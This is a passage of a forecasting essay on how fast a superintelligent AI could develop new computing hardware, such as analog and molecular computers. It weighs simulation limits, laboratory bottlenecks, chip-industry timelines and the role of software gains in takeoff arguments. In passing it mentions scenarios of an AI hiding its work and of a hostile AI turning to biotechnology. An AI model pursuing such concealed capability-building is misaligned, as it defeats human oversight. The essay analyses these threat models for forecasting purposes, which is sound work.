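AI could speed up part of this work. Mamaluy and colleagues want to connect simulations of materials, transistors, circuits and whole computers, so that a program could search for a device with the properties an analog chip needs. Their simulations predicted the conductivity of one such device, a tunnel junction in silicon, before an experiment confirmed it. This is modest evidence that a capable AI could skip some rounds of testing. But the full chain of simulations is only a proposal, and factories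 would still have to make the chips.

### A benchmark that could settle it

A fair test would run the same large language model on the new hardware and on the best available GPU, or compare different models that reach the same accuracy. Both machines would have to respond within the same time limit, and each could use whatever batch size suited it. The testers would measure electricity at the wall, including host computers, cooling and converters. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) recommends reporting energy per request as well as per token, along with speed, batch size, and input and output lengths.

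The test should include long answers. Chung and colleagues measured the 32-billion-parameter model using 95 joules for a typical conversational reply and 2,192 for a reasoning problem, partly because the stored data from long answers left less room for batching. Testers should also repeat the test on analog chips a month later, without reprogramming their weights, to show the effect of drift.

A tenfold improvement over the B200 would mean running that model on about 0.02 to 0.03 joules per conversational token for the whole system. A chip that achieved this while serving hundreds of users would be a major advance for datacenters. If the advantage appeared only with a single user, the chip would be useful mainly in phones, robots and services that need very fast replies.

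## How long it would take to turn a design into working hardware

People who expect a hardware leap within months think a superintelligence would need very little of the building, testing and debugging that new hardware usually requires, while those who expect it to take years or decades think it would still need most of that work.

### A ten-year programme

Suppose that human engineers would need ten years to develop a new kind of computer. They spend six of those years thinking, which includes design, calculation and working out what results mean. The other four go on physical work, such as making parts, building equipment and waiting for experiments to finish. If thinking becomes *a* times faster and physical work shrinks by a factor of *b*, the programme takes

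6/a + 4/b years.

An AI that thinks instantly would still need four years for the physical work. If its better thinking cut that work to a tenth, it would need about five months.

| Time spent thinking | Physical work needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 10 years |
| Half | As now | 7 years |
| None | As now | 4 years |
| None | Half | 2 years |
| None | A tenth | 5 months |
| None | A fiftieth | 1 month |
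| None | 1/200 | 1 week |

Few people in this debate doubt that a superintelligence would think very fast. The disagreement is about the second column. The 60–40 split is illustrative, but changing it affects the total less than changing *b* does. If physical work made up 80% of the programme, a tenfold cut would still bring it down to under ten months.

Whether a tenfold cut, from four years to about five months, is plausible depends on how long each experiment takes. A batch of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory, so four years allows 16 consecutive rounds of making and testing chips, while five months allows one or perhaps two. With only five months, the AI would have to get almost everything right the first time, or find a way to make chips faster. If each round were a week of chemistry, four years would allow about 200 rounds and five months about 20, which leaves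 much more room for mistakes.

### How an AI could need less laboratory time

Some of the time that appears to be spent on physical work is delay between experiments. A human team may take weeks to analyse a result, argue about it and plan the next test. An AI could do this in minutes, at any hour, and thousands of copies could check one another's reasoning before anyone used up a sample.

Running more experiments at once also saves time. Suppose a process works only above a critical temperature, which engineers need to find to within a thousandth of the possible range. If they test one value per round, they can halve the range each time and need ten rounds. With ten values per round they need three rounds, and with a thousand they need only one. At three months per round, testing a thousand values at once cuts the search from two and a half years to three months, but it requires many more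 samples. Running experiments in parallel helps only within a single step, however, because engineers can't tune a process that uses a tool until the tool exists.

Each experiment can also produce more information. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one changes the mixture continuously and measures it every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same time. An AI that learned as much from each extra measurement as from the original ones could come close to the tenfold cut in the example, at least for reactions that can be run in a flowing liquid.

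An AI wouldn't have to build every laboratory itself. Companies already sell made-to-order DNA, proteins and chemicals, and chip factories let several customers share one silicon wafer for test designs. These services suit the protein route that Yudkowsky imagined. They are much less useful for building in diamond, because no contract laboratory sells mechanosynthesis. In 2023 the head of a molecular nanotechnology company wrote in an online discussion that nobody was equipped for the relevant experiments and that getting ready would take years. The carbon transfers that CBN Nano Technologies has since published weaken this point, because an AI could now start from a method that works.

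### What simulation can replace

Simulations accurate enough to replace most experiments could cut physical work by far more than a factor of ten. A computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials argued in a 2023 essay that simulations would not be that accurate. The equations of quantum mechanics describe chemical reactions extremely well, but nobody can solve them exactly except for the smallest systems. Chemists use approximations instead, and the better ones quickly require too much computation as the system grows.

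The most common approximation, density functional theory, replaces the full description of all the electrons with their overall density. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, compared with the seventh power for the most accurate methods in regular use.

| Cost grows with | Extra cost of doubling the system | Size increase from a million times more computing |
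|---|---|---|
| Third power | 8-fold | 100-fold |
| Fourth power | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| Seventh power | 128-fold | 7-fold |

Even a computer a million times more powerful than today's would therefore extend the most accurate calculations to molecules only about seven times as large. Simulating motion over time also takes a lot of computation, because a simulation that follows moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). A single one-microsecond operation by Drexler's arm would take a billion steps.

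The head of the nanotechnology company made the same case more forcefully, and exaggerated in places. Helium is not the largest system that the seventh-power methods can handle, as chemists routinely use them on molecules with a dozen or more atoms. Nor is it a fatal flaw that simple versions of density functional theory miss the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, since chemists now add corrections for it. But small errors in energy do cause large errors in reaction rates, because a rate falls exponentially as the energy barrier rises. If the calculated barrier is wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, a common error, the predicted rate at room temperature is wrong by a factor of

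e^(0.1/0.026) ≈ 50.

An error of 0.2 electronvolts in a reaction's simulated energy barrier makes the predicted rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. A simulation with an error that large can show that a reaction is possible, but not whether it fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a hundred thousand, and whether a molecular factory works depends on that failure rate.

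A commenter replied that protein folding is also extremely hard in theory, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins. Worst-case difficulty is often a poor guide to the cases that matter in practice. A superintelligence might find new regularities in existing data, invent better approximations, or restrict itself to materials that are easy to simulate. The company head answered that AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, which holds hundreds of thousands of experimentally determined structures, and that nothing similar exists for machines made of diamond. CBN's published trials number only in the hundreds.

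This is the most convincing argument for long timelines, but it applies more to the start of a programme than to the end. Each experiment adds data, and some models trained in one area work well in another. The company head gave the example of a machine-learned model trained on crystals that turned out to predict the behaviour of liquids and gases very well. But nobody can tell how far to trust such a model on a new kind of reaction without testing it there.

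Another commenter imagined ten thousand of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments and only 10^30 FLOP of calculation. A 100-megawatt site full of Rubin GPUs, running at their peak 16-bit speed, would take about 200 years to do that much calculation. The commenter gave the team a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company head gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

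The comparison is unfair, because thought alone can't reveal the number of fingers, whereas the laws that govern chemical bonds are known. The team's problem is the amount of computation needed to apply them. It could also over-engineer the design, as the commenter suggested for other inventions, by choosing only reactions with energy margins so large that errors of 0.2 electronvolts would not matter. CBN's results are consistent with this, since its calculations were reliable only when the competing bonds clearly differed in strength. But leaving wide margins everywhere gives a designer fewer reactions to choose from, and may make the machine slower or bulkier.

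### What goes wrong in laboratories

Some obstacles never appear in a simulation because nobody thinks to include them. Moriarty's attempt at mechanosynthesis on diamond produced only a few poor images in ten months. He said the main trouble was preparing the microscope's tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape, his team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. None of Freitas and Merkle's calculations included this problem.

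An AI might have foreseen the problem, since experienced microscopists knew that diamond was difficult. A contaminated sample or a faulty valve would be harder to foresee. Results can also be hard to interpret. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making around 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined its data and argued that none of the compounds was new. Working out what the samples contained took people months.

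Past forecasts also suggest that experts underestimate this kind of work. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive no later than 2010. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have many tools building in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030, but in 2026 experimenters were still placing carbon with one tool at a time. These forecasts were about human researchers, many of them short of money, so they are weak evidence of how fast an AI would go. But they show that understanding the theory well did not help people predict how long the practical work would take.

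The physicist expected nanofactories to take at least another 60 years at the 2023 pace and doubted that AI would shorten this to a few years. An AI that relied on human laboratory staff would have to work at their speed, and replacing them would first require an automated laboratory, which people would take years to build. A commenter answered that a million cooperating superintelligences could build such a laboratory in a year or two with an entire country's help. Until then, people would do only the manual work, and the superintelligences would do all the planning. The commenter guessed that the chance of a very powerful nanofactory within a few years was about 50%, but that the chance of it being made of diamond-like material was only 5%. The physicist's guess for diamond-like material was at most 10%.

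The physicist and the commenter also had different projects in mind. The physicist's AI must hide its work, which rules out most ways to go faster, while the commenter's has open support. Open support seems likely for better computers, because governments and companies already want them.

### How long chip technology has taken

The semiconductor industry has the best records of how long new hardware takes. It has plenty of money, skilled staff and strong reasons to hurry.

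| Development | Start | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | First printed patterns, mid-1980s | 2018–2019 | About 33 years |
| Fin-shaped transistor | First devices, 1989 | 2011 | 22 years |
| Stacked nanosheet transistor | IBM's test chip, 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | Start of construction, 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |

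Extreme ultraviolet lithography took a long time to develop, partly because the light was hard to make. Its light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Chipmakers needed about 250 watts of light for mass production, and early machines delivered roughly 10. Engineers needed repeated tests to learn how to get more light from each droplet and keep the tin off the mirrors.

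But these times include a lot of delay that physics didn't cause. Older lithography kept improving for longer than expected, so chipmakers could put off buying the new machines. The fin-shaped transistor spent years as a research device because the standard design was still good enough. The nanosheet's five years is a better guide to how fast the industry can move once it needs something, although the idea of wrapping a transistor's gate all the way around its channel dates from the 1980s. Factories in Taiwan often take about two years to build, which is less than in Arizona.

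Physical work can go much faster in an emergency. The drug company Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. New vaccines had typically taken around ten years. Money and urgency saved most of the time, because companies built production lines before they knew whether the vaccines worked and ran overlapping trials. They also relied on years of earlier research into the same technology. Still, a programme dominated by physical work was shortened roughly tenfold without superintelligence. Even with a near-instant design, making and testing the vaccine took most of a year.

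### How much AI speeds up research now

AI has already sped up AI research. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

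The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

AI researchers do their experiments on computers, so their whole research cycle gets faster when AI speeds up the design, running and analysis of those experiments. But the ten-year hardware programme would still take seven years if AI doubled only the speed of thinking.

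Progress is uneven even in software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Monitoring long experiments and noticing when something goes wrong is also a large part of laboratory work, so the 79% is encouraging for automated laboratories.

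### Choosing better experiments

The factor *b* depends heavily on how well an AI chooses its experiments, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured directly. The study gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100 GPU, for at most 40 hours of GPU time, so that the test measured participants' judgement rather than their programming skill.

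Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less GPU time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Participants could run only one experiment at a time, so the 2.3 figure measures how much sooner the model finished on the same equipment. A hardware programme needs this kind of saving, and if it carried over fully, it would cut the four years of physical work to about 21 months.

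The best models' advantage in GPU time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so it would reach tenfold in a little over six months if that continued. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the time they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with fast feedback and results that are easy to check. A model that gets an answer within hours can quickly correct a bad guess, whereas the same guess in a chip programme would delay the work by three months.

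The test gave every participant a fixed problem, so it didn't measure how well models decide what to work on. Other tests suggest models are weaker at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. A typical human researcher would agree about 77% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A hardware programme involves many such choices, such as whether to spend the next year on a better inductor or on a different kind of resonator.

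### Why mathematics went faster

In 2026, AI systems solved many math problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics suits them because it needs no equipment and a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Developers can also train a model on its own attempts and reward the ones that pass. According to Newsroom America, this method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

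Success in hardware is easy to define, since engineers can measure how much energy a chip uses and how often it makes an error, but it is slow to confirm. A computer that takes a minute to check a proof can check about half a million in a year, while a chip designer who waits three months for each test gets only four results a year from one series of tests. More factories would allow more series to run at once, but each series would still produce only four results a year.

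AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it will become excellent at the parts of hardware design that a program can check, such as the layout of a circuit, the logic of an adiabatic chip and the motion of a large, rigid molecular part. The head of the nanotechnology company agreed about rigid parts, because simple, fast simulations are good enough when no bonds form or break. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about a new resonator or reaction, where the simulation itself may be wrong.

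### Faster chip design in 2026

AI is now cutting chip design time by about half. OpenAI used its own models to develop Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI, and *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that the project took half the usual development time. OpenAI's models also helped AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, with its next flagship GPU. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this work completed a year of development in less than five months and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by 14%.

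If all of that gain became energy efficiency, it would equal about five months of the industry's long-run trend of 40% a year. The result is more impressive as a saving of time. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture, test and bring into volume production. Designing it 2.4 times as fast would cut the total from 36 months to 22. Instant design would cut it to 12, and only faster factories or fewer test runs could reduce it further.

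Both chips use established manufacturing processes that the factories have already measured in detail. A designer with accurate models of every transistor can be fairly confident that the finished chip will work. Nobody has comparable models for the parts of a molecular computer, and any serious programme to build one would need to collect the measurements early on.

### What to watch for

Chemists could test the case for short timelines by having an AI predict how often each of 20 new mechanosynthesis tools would succeed and how it would fail, before a laboratory made and tested them all. If most of the predictions were right, including those for reactions with narrow energy margins, simulation could replace much of the laboratory work. If the AI did well only on reactions with wide margins, it could still help, but chemists would have to test the other reactions by experiment.

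For chips, the most informative number is how many factory runs a new device needs before it works. If an AI produced, on the second or third run, a vibrating resonator that recovers 99% of its energy, that would be strong evidence that better thinking reduces physical work. It would be evidence against this if AI cut design times to a few weeks over several generations of chips, but the time from the first test device to volume production stayed at five years.

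## How much takeoff arguments depend on a hardware leap

An AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could still be fast even if molecular computers take decades to develop with AI doing the research, or never work at all. This is because most recent arguments for a fast takeoff rely on better software running on ordinary chips. How much the lack of molecular computers would weaken an argument depends on what it uses better hardware for.

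### Cause, amplifier and evidence

Some arguments treat better hardware as the cause of superintelligence, because an AI that designs faster chips and runs on them can finish the next design sooner. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument had this form, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for endless generations to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years to develop, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. These models all depend on chips continuing to improve, so an early ceiling on hardware would stop the acceleration they describe.

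In other arguments, an AI is already superintelligent when it builds better computers, which it uses to think faster or run more copies of itself. Examples are the nanocomputers in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Forethought's scenario in which a large software explosion then speeds up chip research. Without the hardware leap, such an AI would have less computing power but would still be superintelligent.

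Molecular machinery can also serve as evidence of what a superintelligence could do in the physical world. Yudkowsky uses it this way in *AGI Ruin*, and Bostrom quotes the protein route for the same purpose. If diamond-like machines turned out to be impossible, this argument would lose its best-known example, but others might replace it. Cannell, who doubts that such machines are practical, thinks a hostile AI would more likely use biotechnology.

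Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing only as something that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. They give it no role in starting the explosion.

### The circularity objection

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on Bostrom's book, calls his arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular". For example, Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve suddenly when one lagging part of it crossed a threshold. The essay objects that this produces a takeoff in days only if the lagging part itself improves within days, which is what Bostrom needed to show. Bostrom also suggested that a new AI could quickly absorb a huge amount of data. According to the essay, the speed of takeoff depends on how long researchers need to produce the next, better version, and fast reading doesn't shorten that time.

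The objection is most damaging to arguments that use molecular computers to explain how an AI becomes superintelligent. To build them within weeks, an AI would already have to be far better than human engineers, which is the advantage the computers were supposed to explain.

The essay similarly argues that advanced factories can speed up construction only after somebody has built them using older ones. In the comments, a defender of the fast view answered that self-copying molecular machines might double in number every 100 seconds. That would speed up the construction of later factories, but it doesn't explain how the first machine would be built.

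Arguments that use hardware as an amplifier or as evidence avoid circular reasoning because they explicitly assume that a superintelligence already exists. They therefore need a separate explanation of how it arose.

### Software as the first step

The best reply to the objection is that software gains on existing chips could supply the first step. An AI slightly better at research than its predecessor could find a way to train or run models with less compute. The same chips would then support more or better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement. No step requires an AI that is already far ahead, and each step can be tested separately.

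Bostrom's hardware overhang is relevant here. The essay seems right to reject the idea that developers would leave large amounts of hardware idle while working on a promising AI. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company with enough chips for training can run an enormous number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as present models.

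The automation has also started. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only broad human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. These figures count against the essay's assumption that developers would have only human ability to work with until AI matched people. But they don't support the takeoff in hours or days that the essay was attacking, because training a leading model still takes about three months.

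A more serious difficulty is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily extra research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing power initially matter equally, and the number of researchers grows a millionfold while the stock of chips stays fixed. Research output grows about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only doubles if it is one half, because nearly all the new researchers are waiting for chips.

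The paper's baseline model puts the elasticity above 1, but a second model, in which useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, puts it below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If the second model is right, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stall. Takeoff would then depend partly on hardware, though more ordinary chips might be enough to restart it.

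### The sum with and without the leap

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute, chip production on Earth could add 5, and chip technology could add 2 with conventional chips or 6 with chips near the Landauer limit. The hardware leap is the difference between the two chip technology estimates, or 4 orders of magnitude.

| Software gain | Software alone | With conventional chips | With the leap | With conventional chips and more production | With the leap and more production |
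|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its estimated limit | 13 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| Stalls early | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The leap multiplies the total by 10,000 in both rows, but an AI may not need it in both. Suppose superintelligence requires 7 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first AI that can automate research. If software improves to its limit, existing chips are enough. If software progress stalls after 3 orders of magnitude, conventional chips bring the total to only 5, while the leap brings it to 9. The leap therefore matters most when software progress stalls early. Even then, making far more conventional chips could also be enough.

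Forethought equates the full software gain with about four jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if effective compute keeps producing capability as it has so far. At that rate, each jump takes about 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the hardware leap is worth slightly more than one jump.

The software figure is the largest in the sum and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues start from human learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. They assume that GPT-6 would need 10^29, so matching human efficiency would save 5 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 because people spend little of their lives studying, could learn from better material, and have brains that did not evolve for efficient research. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13, and this range is twice as wide as the hardware leap.

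The middle estimate also depends on the starting point, and would fall to 11 if the first AI able to automate research needed only 10^27 FLOP of training. Forethought's later essay uses 13 in its summary and 12 in its main text. Using 12 reduces each total in the table's top row by one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also estimates that present models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, but this is weak confirmation because MacAskill worked on both estimates.

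### Why the totals say nothing about timing

A total of 24 orders of magnitude shows how far progress could go, but it would be the same whether the last four took a month or fifty years. When they arrive depends on how long each improvement takes to produce and put to use.

Chan and colleagues' software model shows the difference. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, which would take around 17 months. Under the same formula, the next ten orders of magnitude take about five weeks, less than half the length of one training run. The formula must therefore fail somewhere between three orders of magnitude and the estimated limit of 13, but that estimate doesn't show where.

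Feedback loops also run at very different speeds. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that redesigns the programs around it, to decades, for some chipmaking equipment. The fastest loops can run out of improvements early because they change only a small part of the system.

Two takeoffs with the same total can therefore look very different. If software supplies 9 orders of magnitude within two years, superintelligence may arrive in a world that otherwise resembles today's. If software supplies 3 and new hardware supplies 6 over the next two decades, governments and companies have much longer to respond. Forethought calls the second kind of future the "bumpy" scenario, in which a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude and is followed by slower growth driven by chips and factories. In Chan and colleagues' model, a stall at that point would come shortly after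 progress had reached ten times its starting speed. Forethought says people have given this scenario little thought.

### More chips in place of better chips

Running ordinary chips on ten times the power increases computing speed as much as making them ten times as efficient. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made this point against Cannell, writing that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory.

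Electricity limits how many more chips can run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share might grow a hundredfold, to 10–30%. That increase would provide half as much as the 200-fold improvement left in conventional chips. Matching the 10,000-fold hardware leap by running more chips would take 10 to 30 times the electricity the world now generates. Davidson and colleagues think solar power on Earth could eventually provide about 3,000 times the energy that today's economy captures, which would be enough, but matching the leap would also require building the solar panels and the factories for 10,000 times as many chips.

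80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the world's total AI computing power doubles roughly every year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost seven years and a 10,000-fold increase about thirteen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that present trends in computing power will continue until 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. Growth could also speed up if AI becomes more profitable. 80,000 Hours calculates that a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a skilled office worker, and its owner could spend the profit on more chips.

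More chips let a developer run more copies of an AI or train a larger one, but they don't necessarily make a single copy think faster. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* notes that many calculations are hard to divide among processors. Reversible and mechanical computers run slowly and have to divide their work too, which reduces the advantage of a hardware leap over adding ordinary chips. For tasks that divide well, many ordinary chips are a close substitute for these computers, though they use more electricity.

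Cannell replied in the same discussion that buying more GPUs was "far far too slow" to provide even a tenfold increase in computing power. That is a good objection to a takeoff lasting days. But computing power is doubling every year, so a tenfold increase takes a little over three years, which is fast enough to matter in most other forecasts. Cannell has also calculated that a one-gigawatt power plant could run 100 million artificial minds if each used as little power as a brain. Even if he is right that conventional computers can't be much more efficient than the brain, a few power plants could run more artificial researchers than the world has human researchers now.

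### How the disputants rate it

Steven Byrnes, who made the strongest case against Cannell's model of wires, didn't think their disagreement directly mattered for the risk from advanced AI, so he had mostly avoided spending time on it.

Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky's argument "entirely depends on efficiency", by which he meant efficiency in a broad sense, including how much a program achieves with each calculation. He argued that an AI slightly smarter than people could become vastly smarter within days in only three ways: much better software on the same hardware, much better chips from existing factories, or an entirely new way of making computers. He regarded molecular nanotechnology as Yudkowsky's fallback in case software gains ran out, and thought his own analysis of the brain ruled out that fallback.

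Several people disagreed in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. One thought the physical limit mattered very little, because an AI could, among many other things, make more GPUs or use optical links. Another argued that a takeoff driven by either hardware or software would be enough to cause disaster, so Cannell had to rule out both. This commenter considered Cannell's software argument much weaker than his hardware argument.

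Cannell accepted part of this. He described his case about software as "softer and less quantitative" and based it largely on his record of predicting that neural networks would improve with scale. His calculations about wires and synapses therefore barely change the largest number in the sum. He also said that he was arguing against a sudden takeoff on conventional hardware, and that he expected smooth but transformative progress leading to a singularity around 2048.

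### What recent forecasts assume

80,000 Hours divides forecasters into two camps. One expects better algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots becoming important later. The other expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, with algorithms contributing little.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, is the main example of the slower view. It includes hardware and software research, and makes rapid expansion of computing capacity more expensive. According to 80,000 Hours, the model's default settings start with an AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks, and the economy then doubles within five years and reaches 30 times its starting size within fifteen. Most of this growth comes from reinvestment in computing hardware, so a takeoff over years can depend heavily on hardware without requiring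 a sudden leap.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relies more on software. It assumes that existing trends in computing power continue, and in most of its simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. That is a gain of 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, which ranges from the early stall in the table to about half of the estimated software limit.

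*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) models automated software research and allows the supply of chips to grow, but explicitly leaves out AI that automates hardware research, chip production or the wider economy. Some of its simulations go from an AI that can fully automate AI research to superintelligence in months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more computing power. Better or more numerous chips would help most in those simulations.

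Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, adjusts its results partly to account for the hardware it leaves out. He raises the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The adjustments also reflect other factors, such as a shift towards research that needs less computing power. But he gives hardware and economic automation as the main reason for the three-year increase, because they could restart a stalled software explosion within that time.
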